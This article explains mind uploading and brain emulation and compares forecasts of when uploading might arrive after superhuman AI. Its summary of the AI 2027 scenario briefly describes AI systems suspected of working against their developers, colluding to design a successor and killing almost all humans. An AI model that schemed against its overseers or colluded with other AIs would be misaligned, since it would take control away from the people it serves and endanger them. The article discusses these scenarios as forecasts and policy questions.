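# Mind uploading and brain emulation in AI forecasts: what is claimed, when, and how the claims are judged

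## What copying a mind would mean

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. In the usual proposal, engineers would record the structure of a brain in fine detail and turn the recording into software, in the hope that the running program would have the person's memories and character and go on thinking as the person would have. Nobody has done this for a human, or done it faithfully for any animal. The idea goes back at least to 1929, when the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined synthetic parts replacing brain cells one by one. It became an engineering proposal in 1989, when the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote a technical report on mapping a whole brain with electron microscopes. Merkle thought a full map of the connections in a human brain was only a few decades away. Some AI forecasts now include dates for uploading, because a machine that did research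 better than people might also work out how to upload a mind.

A neuron is a nerve cell. Branching fibres called dendrites carry signals into it, and a longer fibre, the axon, carries signals out, mostly as brief electrical pulses called spikes. A synapse is a junction where one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change with experience, which is why neuroscientists look there for memory. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo.

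A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that join them. Biologists published the first in 1986, for a worm with 302 neurons, and in 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed one for the adult fruit fly, which has 139,255 neurons. Nearly all connectomes are made from electron microscope images. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that these images show the shapes of cells but very little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires.

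### Simulation and emulation

Whole brain emulation means a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and their causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would, for the same reasons. A simulation need only match the behaviour. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* (2026) illustrates the difference with weather forecasts and a games console. A weather forecast is a simulation that gets next week roughly right and then drifts, because its approximations are coarser than the real atmosphere. An emulator for the Nintendo 64, an old games console, reproduces the logic of the console's processor, memory and graphics, so a laptop can run the games as they ran on the original machine. People who want to copy minds care so much about the inner workings because getting them right gives reason to trust the copy in situations that nobody has tested.

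*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford University and that later forecasts still draw on, defines the difference between simulating and emulating a brain mathematically. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t. A rule f determines the next state from the current state and the inputs I: x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Another rule, g, determines the outputs from the state: O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model that gave the right outputs through a clever choice of G, but whose F did not match f, would not be an emulation.

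An exact copy is too strict a standard, because no model could track a living brain moment by moment for long. Networks of only three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until the two histories have nothing in common. Sandberg and Bostrom instead accept a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own random noise. Such an emulation would do something the original might have done on a given afternoon, but not exactly what the original would have done.

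Another question is how detailed the copy has to be. The console emulator ignores the electrons in the chips, because only the logic affects the game. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no level below which the detail stops mattering. They list eleven candidate levels, from whole functional modules down to quantum physics. In an informal poll at their workshop, most of the experts favoured somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside each cell. The poll recorded only opinions, and Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the question open.

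### Chatbots, generic brains and particular people

A chatbot trained on someone's messages is a simulation of how that person writes. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a diary, which may reproduce the author's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none. A more capable model would invent more plausibly, but the memory would still be missing from the diary. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT and its rivals, which he describes as very successful simulations.

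Convincing behaviour is weak evidence of emulation. *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 preprint, describes how researchers got a network based on a worm's connectome to drive the body of a virtual fly (covered in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

Even a true emulation need not be a copy of a particular person. A generic emulation would model a typical human brain, using measurements of many brains and known human biology. It might think, and it would be useful for testing drugs, but it would have no particular person's memories. An upload is a running emulation of one particular person, and building it requires data on the wiring of that person's brain. Writers often blur the two. For example, the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives "mind uploading" as another name for whole brain emulation.

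In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its demonstration joined an existing model of the fly brain to an existing virtual body. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) gives questions to ask of any such claim, including whether the system carries the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual. If it does not, "it is a generic model, not an upload".

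### Three proposed routes

Most researchers expect destructive scanning, which the brain does not survive, to come first. Technicians would fix a brain chemically to hold its structure in place, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Software would align the images and trace every neuron from slice to slice, people would correct its mistakes, and the resulting map would go into a computer model. Sandberg and Bostrom give two reasons why nobody expects to scan a living brain in this detail. Brain tissue moves with every heartbeat, in cats by more than a hundred micrometres. Magnetic resonance imaging, the only non-invasive method they thought worth considering, cannot resolve anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres because water diffuses through living tissue, and the thinnest axons are around 150 times finer than that.

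Gradual replacement would keep the person awake throughout. The philosopher David Chalmers describes the most discussed version in *Mind Uploading* (2014). A tiny robot attaches to one neuron, learns to imitate the neuron's responses and connections, then replaces it and passes the processing to a computer by radio. Robots repeat this across the brain until no biological neurons remain. The attraction is philosophical, since there is no moment when the person stops and a copy starts. It is also by far the hardest route to engineer. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that the machinery would have to read a living, changing brain and connect to it at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre, and that anyone who had such machinery could more easily take a brain apart and scan it. They doubt that gradual replacement would come first, though they allow that people might come to prefer it.

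Reconstructing a mind from records would not require a preserved brain. Chalmers imagines a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, working from whatever a person left behind, such as writings, video, medical scans, genetic material and the recollections of friends. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a recording of everything a person sees and does over a lifetime would hold far too little information. It would come to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths. That leaves under two bits for each synapse, before using any of them to specify which neurons it connects.

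Their calculation slightly understates Chalmers's case. Human brains have a great deal in common, and a superintelligence could fill in the shared part from general knowledge of the species, as Chalmers suggests when he mentions the constraints on how a human system can be built. But a generic emulation would already have that shared part. The records would have to supply everything particular to the one person, and a record such as a video of a dinner party contains very little of what the guests chose not to mention.

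### A scan, a model and a computer

Copying a mind by scanning requires a scan of the brain, a model of how neurons work, and a computer able to run the result. Even a perfect scan is useless without the model, because it is a still picture of a system that works by changing. The model alone can't copy a particular person.

The model has two parts, and much of the later disagreement about dates depends on the distinction between them. The forward dynamics are the rules by which a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds to seconds. The update rules govern how synapses and neurons change over minutes to days, and learning and memory depend on them. With the forward dynamics alone, one could run a brain whose synapses stay frozen at the strengths they had when scanned, so it could not form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that such a system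 would behave plausibly for seconds or perhaps minutes.

Researchers have to learn these rules by recording living neurons, disturbing them and observing what follows, because the rules cannot be read directly from a dead brain. No method can do this for every cell in a human brain, so the rules for a human upload would come largely from animals and laboratory tissue, on the assumption that they also apply to the brain being copied.

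Sandberg and Bostrom argued that nobody needs to understand how a brain produces intelligence in order to emulate one, so they deliberately left this off the list of requirements. It would be enough to have the parts, the connections and the local rules, and the intelligence ought to follow, much as a copyist can reproduce a text in a language he cannot read. They list this as an assumption of the whole programme. In practice, they conceded, some understanding would be necessary, if only to know which data to collect and how to tell whether the copy works.

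The computer must hold the state of every modelled synapse and update all of them fast enough. It must also supply at least a rudimentary body and surroundings, because a brain with no input or output gives no sign of whether it is working.

### Grades of success

Sandberg and Bostrom set out nine criteria of success, which run from an inventory of parts to the survival of a person.

| Grade | Name | What would count as reaching it |
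|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of every kind of object in the brain at a chosen size, with its properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A three-dimensional scan of a whole brain at high resolution |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has its counterpart in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model that shows basic activity typical of the species, such as sleeping and waking states |
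| 4 | Species generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn, belonging to nobody in particular |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a social role, such as a job; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell it from the original |
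| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original person |

Grade 3 is the first that involves a running emulation. Grade 5 is the lowest that deserves to be called an upload, and it can be tested, at least in animals, by training a snail or an insect before scanning it and checking whether the emulation still has the trained response. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set the last three grades aside as poorly understood and hard to test, and they were unsure how these relate to the others. The grades need not be reached in order, since a chatbot that a dead man's old correspondents mistook for him would have gone some way towards 6a without reaching any of the grades from 1a to 5.

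People who disagree about dates often have different grades in mind. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, defended the company's fly by telling The Verge that uploading has "different levels". He has a point, since Sandberg and Bostrom's scale also has levels. But *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* gives a good reply: if any model that borrows from a connectome is a partial upload, then the field had partial uploads well before Eon's, and the term no longer distinguishes anything. The same problem affects more careful work. Schons has published estimates of when human brain emulation might arrive, and on the reading in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, they appear to concern a generic brain with frozen synapses, which is grade 3 or a little above it. Copying a relative is at least one grade higher, and probably two, so these estimates are not dates for that.

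People give three broad answers to whether and when a person could be copied. Some expect it within years of AI that outperforms human researchers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that if AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can, arrived tomorrow, whole brain emulation would probably still take a year or more, because slicing tissue and testing the method on mice can only be sped up so much. Others put it several decades away or further, among them Schons, who in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls human-scale emulation within our lifetime "a monumental task". A third group holds that no computer model would be the person, either because only living tissue can be conscious or because a copy, however good, is somebody else. Chalmers sets out both of those positions and leans against them, but says he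 would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading himself.

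## What AI scenarios and policy papers say about uploading

Some people who expect uploading soon after superhuman AI have named a month for it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research and build better and better successors. OpenBrain announces in July 2027 that it has reached AGI. Three months later, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using a model that researchers suspect of working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee pulls back, people stay in control, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028.

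A panel next to the story on the website sorts technologies into things that exist, emerging technology and science fiction, and moves them toward the first category as the reader scrolls through the months. Bender and Hanna (2025) read out parts of the panel in *AGI*, an episode of their podcast about AI hype, less than three weeks after the scenario appeared. Image recognition was among the things that exist, and self-replicating nanobots were the most distant item under science fiction.

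The dates for uploading come from a reader's record of the panel. In *Brain uploading by October 2028*, a message to an online discussion group, Clark (2025) noted that brain uploading becomes an emerging technology in April 2028 and an existing one in October 2028. Clark admitted that the dates might seem "absurdly close", both to the present and to each other, but thought exponential change works that way. He would not have been surprised if the dates were off by many months, but he did not expect them to be off by many years.

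### Months after superintelligence

Clark did not mention which ending he was reading, and the wait between superintelligence and uploading depends on it.

| Milestone in the story | Date | Months until uploading is emerging (April 2028) | Months until uploading exists (October 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain announces AGI (both endings) | July 2027 | 9 | 15 |
| Superintelligence, race ending | December 2027 | 4 | 10 |
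| Superintelligence, slowdown ending | April 2028 | 0 | 6 |

Uploading comes ten months after superintelligence in the race ending, or six months after if Clark's dates belong to the slowdown ending. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimated a wait of a year or more after AGI, so the fifteen months here are near the low end of its range.

What would have to work by October 2028 depends on how strictly the writers use the word "existing". The examples that Bender and Hanna read out suggest that the writers use it loosely. Self-driving cars counted as existing, although Bender objected that people monitor them remotely and that the cars get confused by a traffic cone on the bonnet. AGI already counted as emerging in the story's December 2025, nineteen months before OpenBrain announces it. So a technology may count as "emerging" before anyone has it, and as "existing"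 when it works only with help. On that reading, a single, seriously flawed upload made at enormous cost might be enough for October 2028. A service that ordinary people could buy would presumably come later.

Clark also wrote down the dates for mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which could be very hard for natural defences to fight. It becomes an emerging technology in January 2027 and an existing one in December 2030, a gap of nearly four years, compared with six months for uploading. Exponential change can't explain the difference, since it would apply to both. Perhaps the writers thought few people would want to build mirror life, which in the story could probably destroy the biosphere, while many would want to be uploaded. Or the dates may be rough guesses.

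Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story their best guess and give "predictive accuracy" as their goal, but they also describe it as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. They are much less sure about what happens after 2026, because AI then speeds up AI research and small errors compound.

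They do give a range for one stretch of the story. During 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at every task, and the writers think this could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster. Five times slower would put superintelligence at the end of 2031 and, with the same ten-month wait, uploading in October 2032. Five times faster would put uploading in January 2028. The true range is wider, because the starting point could move too.

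The ten months are harder to assess because the story doesn't explain the figure. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. Their published research covers when AI reaches each milestone, how fast it improves after that, what goals it might have and how well companies guard it. This work is a good basis for a story about an AI company, but it gives much less support to a date for slicing, imaging and modelling a human brain.

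Bender and Hanna reject the whole exercise as science fiction with invented numbers, and they dispute that AGI is coming at all. A narrower version of their objection, applied only to uploading, is more persuasive, because the uploading dates could be baseless even if all the predictions about AI came true.

### Brain scans in one ending, copies in the other

Uploading plays only a small part in the story of *AI 2027* itself. In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1, which shares their goals and cares nothing for people. In mid-2030 it infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, then triggers the diseases with a chemical spray. Robots scan the victims' brains, "placing copies in memory for future study or revival". A footnote adds: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably."

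The scanned people are never revived, and in 2035 their scans are still in a memory bank, along with the genomes of animals and plants. By then Consensus-1 has bioengineered some human-like creatures, which sit in office-like surroundings all day and approve of its work. If uploading has existed since October 2028, as the panel indicates, Consensus-1 could have run the stored people for years. Instead it made new creatures, evidently for something like human company. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, the dead have reached only grade 1b, a complete scan. The story therefore shows that a technology can exist without anybody using it for the benefit of the people scanned, which a date on a panel can't show.

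In the slowdown ending, people have robots, fusion power, quantum computers and cures for many diseases by 2029. Uploading is not among these, but it appears in a footnote about decisions that society has to make collectively or that the government enforces. One is whether people are "allowed to “upload” their brains and make arbitrary numbers of copies of themselves". Others concern property rights in space, the rights and welfare of digital minds, and the use of AI to convert one's neighbours to an ideology. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave all of these questions open.

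The footnote belongs to 2029, which is consistent with the technology arriving in October 2028. It is more about the number of copies than about survival. A person who can make ten thousand copies overnight raises hard questions for elections, wages and any benefit the state pays to each citizen, whereas a single uploaded person raises them for a family and perhaps a court.

### A plan that postpones superintelligence to 2040

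In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to control the supply of AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and raise the permitted level of AI together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement it would have arrived in 2030.

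If uploading followed superintelligence by six to ten months, as in the earlier story, it would come in 2030 or 2031 without the agreement and in 2040 or 2041 with it. This is only arithmetic, and the plan gives a reason to doubt the later dates. According to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the two countries pause in the mid-2030s at AIs about as capable as the best human experts, then put millions or billions of them to work on AI safety and nearly every other problem. If uploading needs a vast number of excellent researchers but nothing smarter, it could arrive in the 2030s, before superintelligence.

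Alexander co-wrote the first scenario and wrote some of the text of the second, though the opinions in his summary are his own. The benefits he expects in the 2030s include cures for various diseases, an income for everyone and probably flying cars. He doesn't mention uploading, but his summary is poor evidence of what the full plan contains, since the plan has more than a dozen supplements. If the AIs need until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence is safe, he thinks people should give them the time, since "we've probably conquered aging by this point anyway". Conquering ageing would remove one of the main reasons for wanting an upload, which is that the body wears out.

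The last part of the plan covers what happens after superintelligence, including what kind of auction decides who gets how many galaxies. Alexander says the writers moved it to an epilogue and a supplement on space because they feared that policymakers in Washington would "get weirded out". A policy paper may leave out uploading because its authors think it impossible, or because they expect it but don't want to lose their readers. Many papers would also have no reason to mention it. A paper that looks ahead to 2030 needs to discuss uploading only if its authors expect superintelligence before then and uploading within months of it.

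The plan was not written with uploads in mind, and parts of it would need rewriting if they came. Once AI can do most office work, the government pays every citizen a dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. At the 2035 rate, an upload who made a thousand copies could claim $1.6 billion a year unless the law counted them all as one person. Dividing space among individuals would raise the same problem. The plan's rules for space also forbid slavery and torture, but the writers concede that it may take a superintelligence to work out exactly what those words cover. The definitions would matter especially to uploads running on other people's computers.

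### A later estimate from the head of an AI company

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has expected powerful AI at roughly the same time as the scenario writers but puts uploading much later. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what such AI might achieve in the five to ten years after it arrives. He thought uploading was almost certainly possible in principle, but expected technical and social obstacles to delay it beyond that period, even with powerful AI to help.

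Amodei was more optimistic about biology, suggesting that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into those same five to ten years. If he is right on both points, uploading is harder than anything biologists would otherwise have achieved in the rest of the century. His caution about uploading is especially notable because his company sells AI, which gave him good reason to promise a lot.

Amodei has also written that AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and will almost certainly arrive by 2030. Five to ten years after those dates is 2031 to 2040, and uploading would come after that period. He and Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore agree fairly closely about when AI will be able to do the research, but they disagree about how long the research would take. The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues puts uploading fifteen months after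 AGI, while Amodei's estimate implies more than five years, possibly well over ten. Knowing when AGI will arrive would do little to settle when uploading will. Neither side explains how it reached its estimate; Amodei gave uploading a few lines, and the scenario gives its date in a panel beside the text.

### What the writers want uploading for

Some writers see uploading as a benefit that AI might bring, like a cure for cancer. Its appeal is safety from accident and disease, since a mind stored as data could be kept in several places and restored after a disaster. Anyone who wants this needs uploading to arrive while their brain is still alive or well preserved. The difference between Amodei's dates and the scenario's could therefore decide whether an eighty-year-old has any chance of being uploaded.

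Others treat uploading as the point at which human history stops looking familiar. They write about "digital people", minds that run as software, with uploads as the easiest example to imagine. Such minds could run in many copies, and whoever controlled the computers could choose what they experienced. The argument depends mainly on those two abilities, so any technology that offered both would have similar consequences, even if no one ever scanned a brain. These writers worry less about the exact date of the first upload than about the first few years afterwards, when early decisions about who may copy minds, and on what terms, could become impossible to reverse. Some add that large differences in power have usually led to abuse, and that a person who could make unlimited loyal copies of himself would have more power over others than anyone has had before.

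A smaller group wants uploading as protection against AI. Human minds running on fast computers might keep up with artificial ones, or do the research needed to make AI safe. People in this group have asked whether working on uploading might achieve more than trying to persuade governments to halt AI. The two approaches may be compatible, since a halt would leave more time to finish the work on uploading.

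This use has the strictest deadline, because the uploads have to be ready before superintelligence is. If Clark's dates apply to both endings of *AI 2027*, uploads arrive ten months after superintelligence in the race ending and six months after it in the slowdown. On Amodei's estimate, they arrive later still. Of these futures, only the AI Futures Project's plan leaves time for uploads, in the years when human-level AIs are at work and the two governments are still holding superintelligence back.

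## The case that superhuman AI would make it possible within a few years

People who expect uploading soon after superhuman AI usually base this on how much research AI could do, not on a belief that neuroscience is already close. They expect that AI will soon outperform human researchers and that companies will be able to run vast numbers of copies. They argue that most of the remaining work is mental, such as tracing neurons through images or finding equations that fit recordings of living cells. The rest is laboratory work, which more microscopes and robots would speed up. A project that would occupy human scientists for decades might therefore take AIs a year or two.

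The most detailed test of this argument is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which djbinder published on the discussion site LessWrong in April 2026. djbinder, who has a doctorate in physics and has researched biosecurity for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, accepts much of the argument. Claude, an AI model, helped with the calculations and wrote most of the appendices. djbinder calls the estimates rough, but they are useful because they split the project into steps, so a reader who distrusts one number can change it and see the effect.

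### How much of the work is thinking

The work of tracing neurons is the best evidence that the bottleneck is mental labour. Software can follow a neuron from one slice of brain to the next, but it makes mistakes. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, expert reviewers spent over three and a half hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, djbinder calculates, a whole human brain would need about 300 billion hours of checking, or a year of full-time work for about 150 million people. Superhuman AI would remove this obstacle almost entirely.

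Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people in the world who work specifically on brain emulation, and according to djbinder almost none of them are trying to find the update rules. Some of the remaining problems may be unsolved only because so few people have worked on them.

AI will speed up some of the tasks involved in uploading more than others. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a November 2023 discussion of his plan for uploading, davidad ranked the tasks that AI would speed up. He put image analysis first, because deep learning had been speeding it up since 2017. He then listed modelling a nervous system's activity from its wiring, steering microscopes so that they collect more information from less light, and designing the microscopes themselves. Running the factories that build the microscopes and replacing parts as they fail came last, and he thought this would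 need something close to superintelligence.

Sandberg worried more about finding out what is missing. If a team simulates scanned tissue and the activity doesn't match the living sample, the fault could lie in the simulation, the scan or the recording, and AI assistants could check all of these at once. But the cause could also be a biological process that the team never thought to measure. Sandberg feared that researchers would keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data, instead of looking for the missing process. Finding it takes reasoning, so a superhuman AI ought to do it better than people, but the AI would still need clues from experiments.

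Schons, writing for Asimov Press, expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that each depend on the one before. Arithmetic supports his doubt. Suppose uploading would take human scientists twenty years, including five spent waiting for cells to grow, tissue to soak and machines to arrive. Even an AI that thought infinitely fast would need those five years unless it found a way to shorten the waits.

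### Waiting for neurons to grow

Money can speed up work that is limited by a shortage of machines. Thousands of microscopes can image separate blocks of the same brain, so twelve times as many would finish a one-year scan in a month. That many microscopes do not exist yet, but djbinder thinks building them would be a modest industrial job that could proceed alongside the biological work. Money helps much less when a step cannot begin until another has finished, and djbinder finds three such steps.

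| Step | Estimated time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature. Two batches may be enough if simulations do most of the work; otherwise it takes three or four |
| Check the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | The scan takes weeks, and the team then compares the emulation with the animal's behaviour. One or two rounds seem likely |
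| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation takes several weeks whatever the budget; the rest depends on equipment |

The order matters because scanning destroys the brain. If the team scanned a person first and then learned that some unrecorded molecule was important, it could not rescan the brain to get the missing data.

The steps add up to between seven and twenty months. djbinder's own total is about six months at the "very optimistic end", and more realistically over twelve. The six-month estimate depends on simulations replacing most of the experiments, everything working the first time, and somebody spending about $10 billion on equipment. The memo's summary gives a longer estimate of several years after AGI, which probably allows for failures and for a careful team that wants to test on monkeys before people.

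A superhuman AI could try to shorten the longest step by simulating the molecules in a synapse instead of growing neurons. Simulation now costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much per measurement as the real experiment. An AI could lower that cost, but it could do little about the price of growing real neurons except choose its experiments well so that it needs fewer of them. The team would still have to grow at least one batch of neurons to check the simulated rules, which takes one to three months. The AI also couldn't speed up the fixing and staining of a brain, because both depend on how fast chemicals soak into tissue.

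The least certain part of the schedule is how much data the first step needs. djbinder estimates that a million measurements of neurons would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but does not know which number of measurements is closer to what is needed. The mouse test is also a weak point. Slightly wrong update rules might act like long-term use of a drug, leaving the person recognisable but with altered moods and a different way of learning. A test lasting a few weeks would show whether an emulated mouse could still run a maze, but it would be much less likely to reveal a change in temperament that took a year to develop and that the mouse couldn't report.

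A superintelligence might be able to scan brains without slicing them. djbinder is doubtful, because the information fills the whole volume of the brain and no known signal could carry that much out of living tissue without damaging it. But djbinder admits to not having thought very hard about alternatives such as nanobots. Sandberg was more hopeful about nanotechnology and imagined a sensor-covered chip that would take tissue apart and identify its molecules, though he said nobody could build one yet. If such a device is possible, djbinder's schedule may be too long.

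This supports the argument for early uploading fairly well, because the waits that djbinder could identify add up to months rather than decades. But the schedule can only include problems that somebody has already thought of, and twenty months leaves little time for any others.

### Which assumption moves the date

The date of uploading depends on when AI takes over the research and how long the research then takes. The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing to delay it. Slower forecasts put full automation of human work around 2040. The table adds three possible lags to each date. A lag of one year would mean djbinder's schedule goes nearly to plan, and five years allows for failed tests and slow factories. Twenty years would mean either that AI barely helps or that the brain is much harder to model than expected.

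| AI takes over the research | Uploading after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2031 | 2035 | 2050 |
| 2040 | 2041 | 2045 | 2060 |

If AI arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, uploading comes ten years later whatever the lag. Raising the lag from one year to five delays uploading by only four years, but raising it from one to twenty delays it by nineteen. People who are sure the lag is short should therefore argue mostly about when AI will arrive. Those who think it could be twenty years will learn more by asking how much of the remaining work is mental, since that determines the lag.

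A twenty-year lag is hard to believe if superhuman AI arrives in 2030. It would put uploading in 2050, and Schons already expects the first human brain emulation by the late 2040s, with very wide error bars, even though he doubts that AI will speed up the whole project. Someone who accepts his date and still puts uploading in 2050 must think that twenty years of superhuman research would make almost no difference. One defence is that his date is for a generic brain, not a particular person. A long lag is even harder to believe if AI arrives in 2040, because human scientists will have had another ten years to work on the problem.

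### davidad's plan

People who want uploads as protection against AI hope they will help with alignment, the problem of getting a powerful AI to pursue the goals that people intend. The idea is old. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon suggested that emulations might help people build safe AI, but warned that emulation would not be "a stable resting point". A world with uploads could still build a superintelligence, and uploads might try to turn themselves into one.

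davidad's version begins with the observation that alignment research may be too slow to keep up with AI. The usual remedies are to slow AI down or to make the researchers more productive. He proposed running the researchers faster, as uploads. OpenAI had a similar plan to build an automated alignment scientist, but an upload would start out as a human being, and so might be easier to trust than a language model. davidad called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads "before 2040, maybe even faster, given unlimited funding".

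The plan depends on davidad's argument, in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, that a scan could ignore most of a cell's contents and record its membranes and synapses. People can react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse across a synapse but not much further, so all other fast signalling must be electrical. Electrical signals need a voltage difference, which in brain tissue can exist only across a membrane.

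davidad thought their shapes would not be enough, because the proteins embedded in a membrane determine how it responds, and there are probably dozens of kinds that differ in important ways. So the plan calls for expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can see its synapses, and for fluorescent tags that tell the proteins apart. davidad estimated about a 70% chance that these proteins would be a serious obstacle. To test the method, researchers would grow organoids, which are small clumps of human neurons, and record their activity while they were alive. Then they would scan the organoids and check whether a model built from the scan produced the same activity.

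In the discussion davidad estimated the cost of the microscopes. A human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanded elevenfold in each direction, they would fill about 1.9 cubic metres, which one microscope would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds to image. Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. If a cell's proteins could be inferred from its size and shape, the project could instead use X-rays from particle accelerators, for about $3 billion. Testing whether they can be would require measuring the proteins in samples from every region of the brain, so the cheaper method would still need the same chemistry first.

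A more basic problem is that the argument about speed covers only fast processes. One reader objected that the things people care about take more than five minutes of thought, and so may depend on changes in the synapses. jacobjacob recalled hearing davidad say that an upload made this way might be like the patient H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories after brain surgery. H.M. could still hold a conversation but could not have followed a research project from one day to the next. An uploaded alignment researcher would have to learn, which requires the update rules, and djbinder expects those to take longest.

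### Late, expensive and hard to trust

The idea came up again in July 2026, in the comments on the AI Futures Project's plan. One commenter asked what the world should do with a long halt in AI development and suggested first making people more intelligent, then perhaps uploading "some smart and wise people" instead of building a superintelligence from scratch. The uploads would run at high speed and improve themselves until they could stop anyone else from building one. One of the plan's writers replied, about enhanced humans in general, that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already very clever. This is a good objection, and it applies to uploads too, because whoever chose the people to copy would have to judge their wisdom as well as their intelligence. Another commenter thought emulation was much riskier than most other ways of making people smarter.

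djbinder has three objections to using uploads for safety. The most important is timing. If emulation needs AGI to make it quick, the uploads appear at least a year after the machines they were supposed to make safe, and AI is unlikely to stop improving while everyone waits for them.

Uploads would also be expensive. An hour of an upload's work would cost between 40 and 200 times as much as an hour of the same person's work in the flesh, and AI would be much cheaper than either. An upload would run at most about five times faster than a living brain, which weakens the original reason for the plan, to run the researchers faster.

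The last objection is that an emulation might not be trustworthy. Small doses of a drug and minor genetic differences can change how a person thinks, so small errors in an emulation might too, and could produce somebody "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy would wake up in circumstances no human has faced. djbinder also thinks researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person. Those who hope to learn about human values by studying an upload could interview living people instead, which would not require killing anyone.

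Sandberg answered some of this by arguing that people have long experience of how human minds go wrong, and that an emulation's failures would usually be "human, all too human". He added that researchers could test whether an emulation behaved as it did for the same reasons as a living brain. davidad made the usual argument for emulation over imitation, that a model with the right inner workings is a safer guide to new situations. These are reasons to trust an accurate emulation, but djbinder's worry is about an inaccurate one. The dispute therefore depends on the update rules and how well anyone could test them before relying on the upload's advice.

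### A long halt

Defenders of the idea can answer the objections about timing and cost by supposing that governments stop AI from advancing. Uploads would then not have to arrive before superintelligence, and it would matter less that AI could do the same work for less money. djbinder agrees that this is the best case for uploading.

The halt would have to come at the right moment. If governments stopped AI before it could do the research, people would have to develop uploading without its help, which Schons estimates would take until the late 2040s or much later. If they stopped it later, AI could do the work in a year or a few years, but governments would then have to restrain systems that were already nearly able to improve themselves. The AI Futures Project's plan combines the two approaches, with a temporary shutdown followed by slow AI progress. This leaves many years with AIs of about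 human level before superintelligence arrives in 2040. Some commenters on the plan would rather stop sooner and keep the halt in place for more than 25 years.

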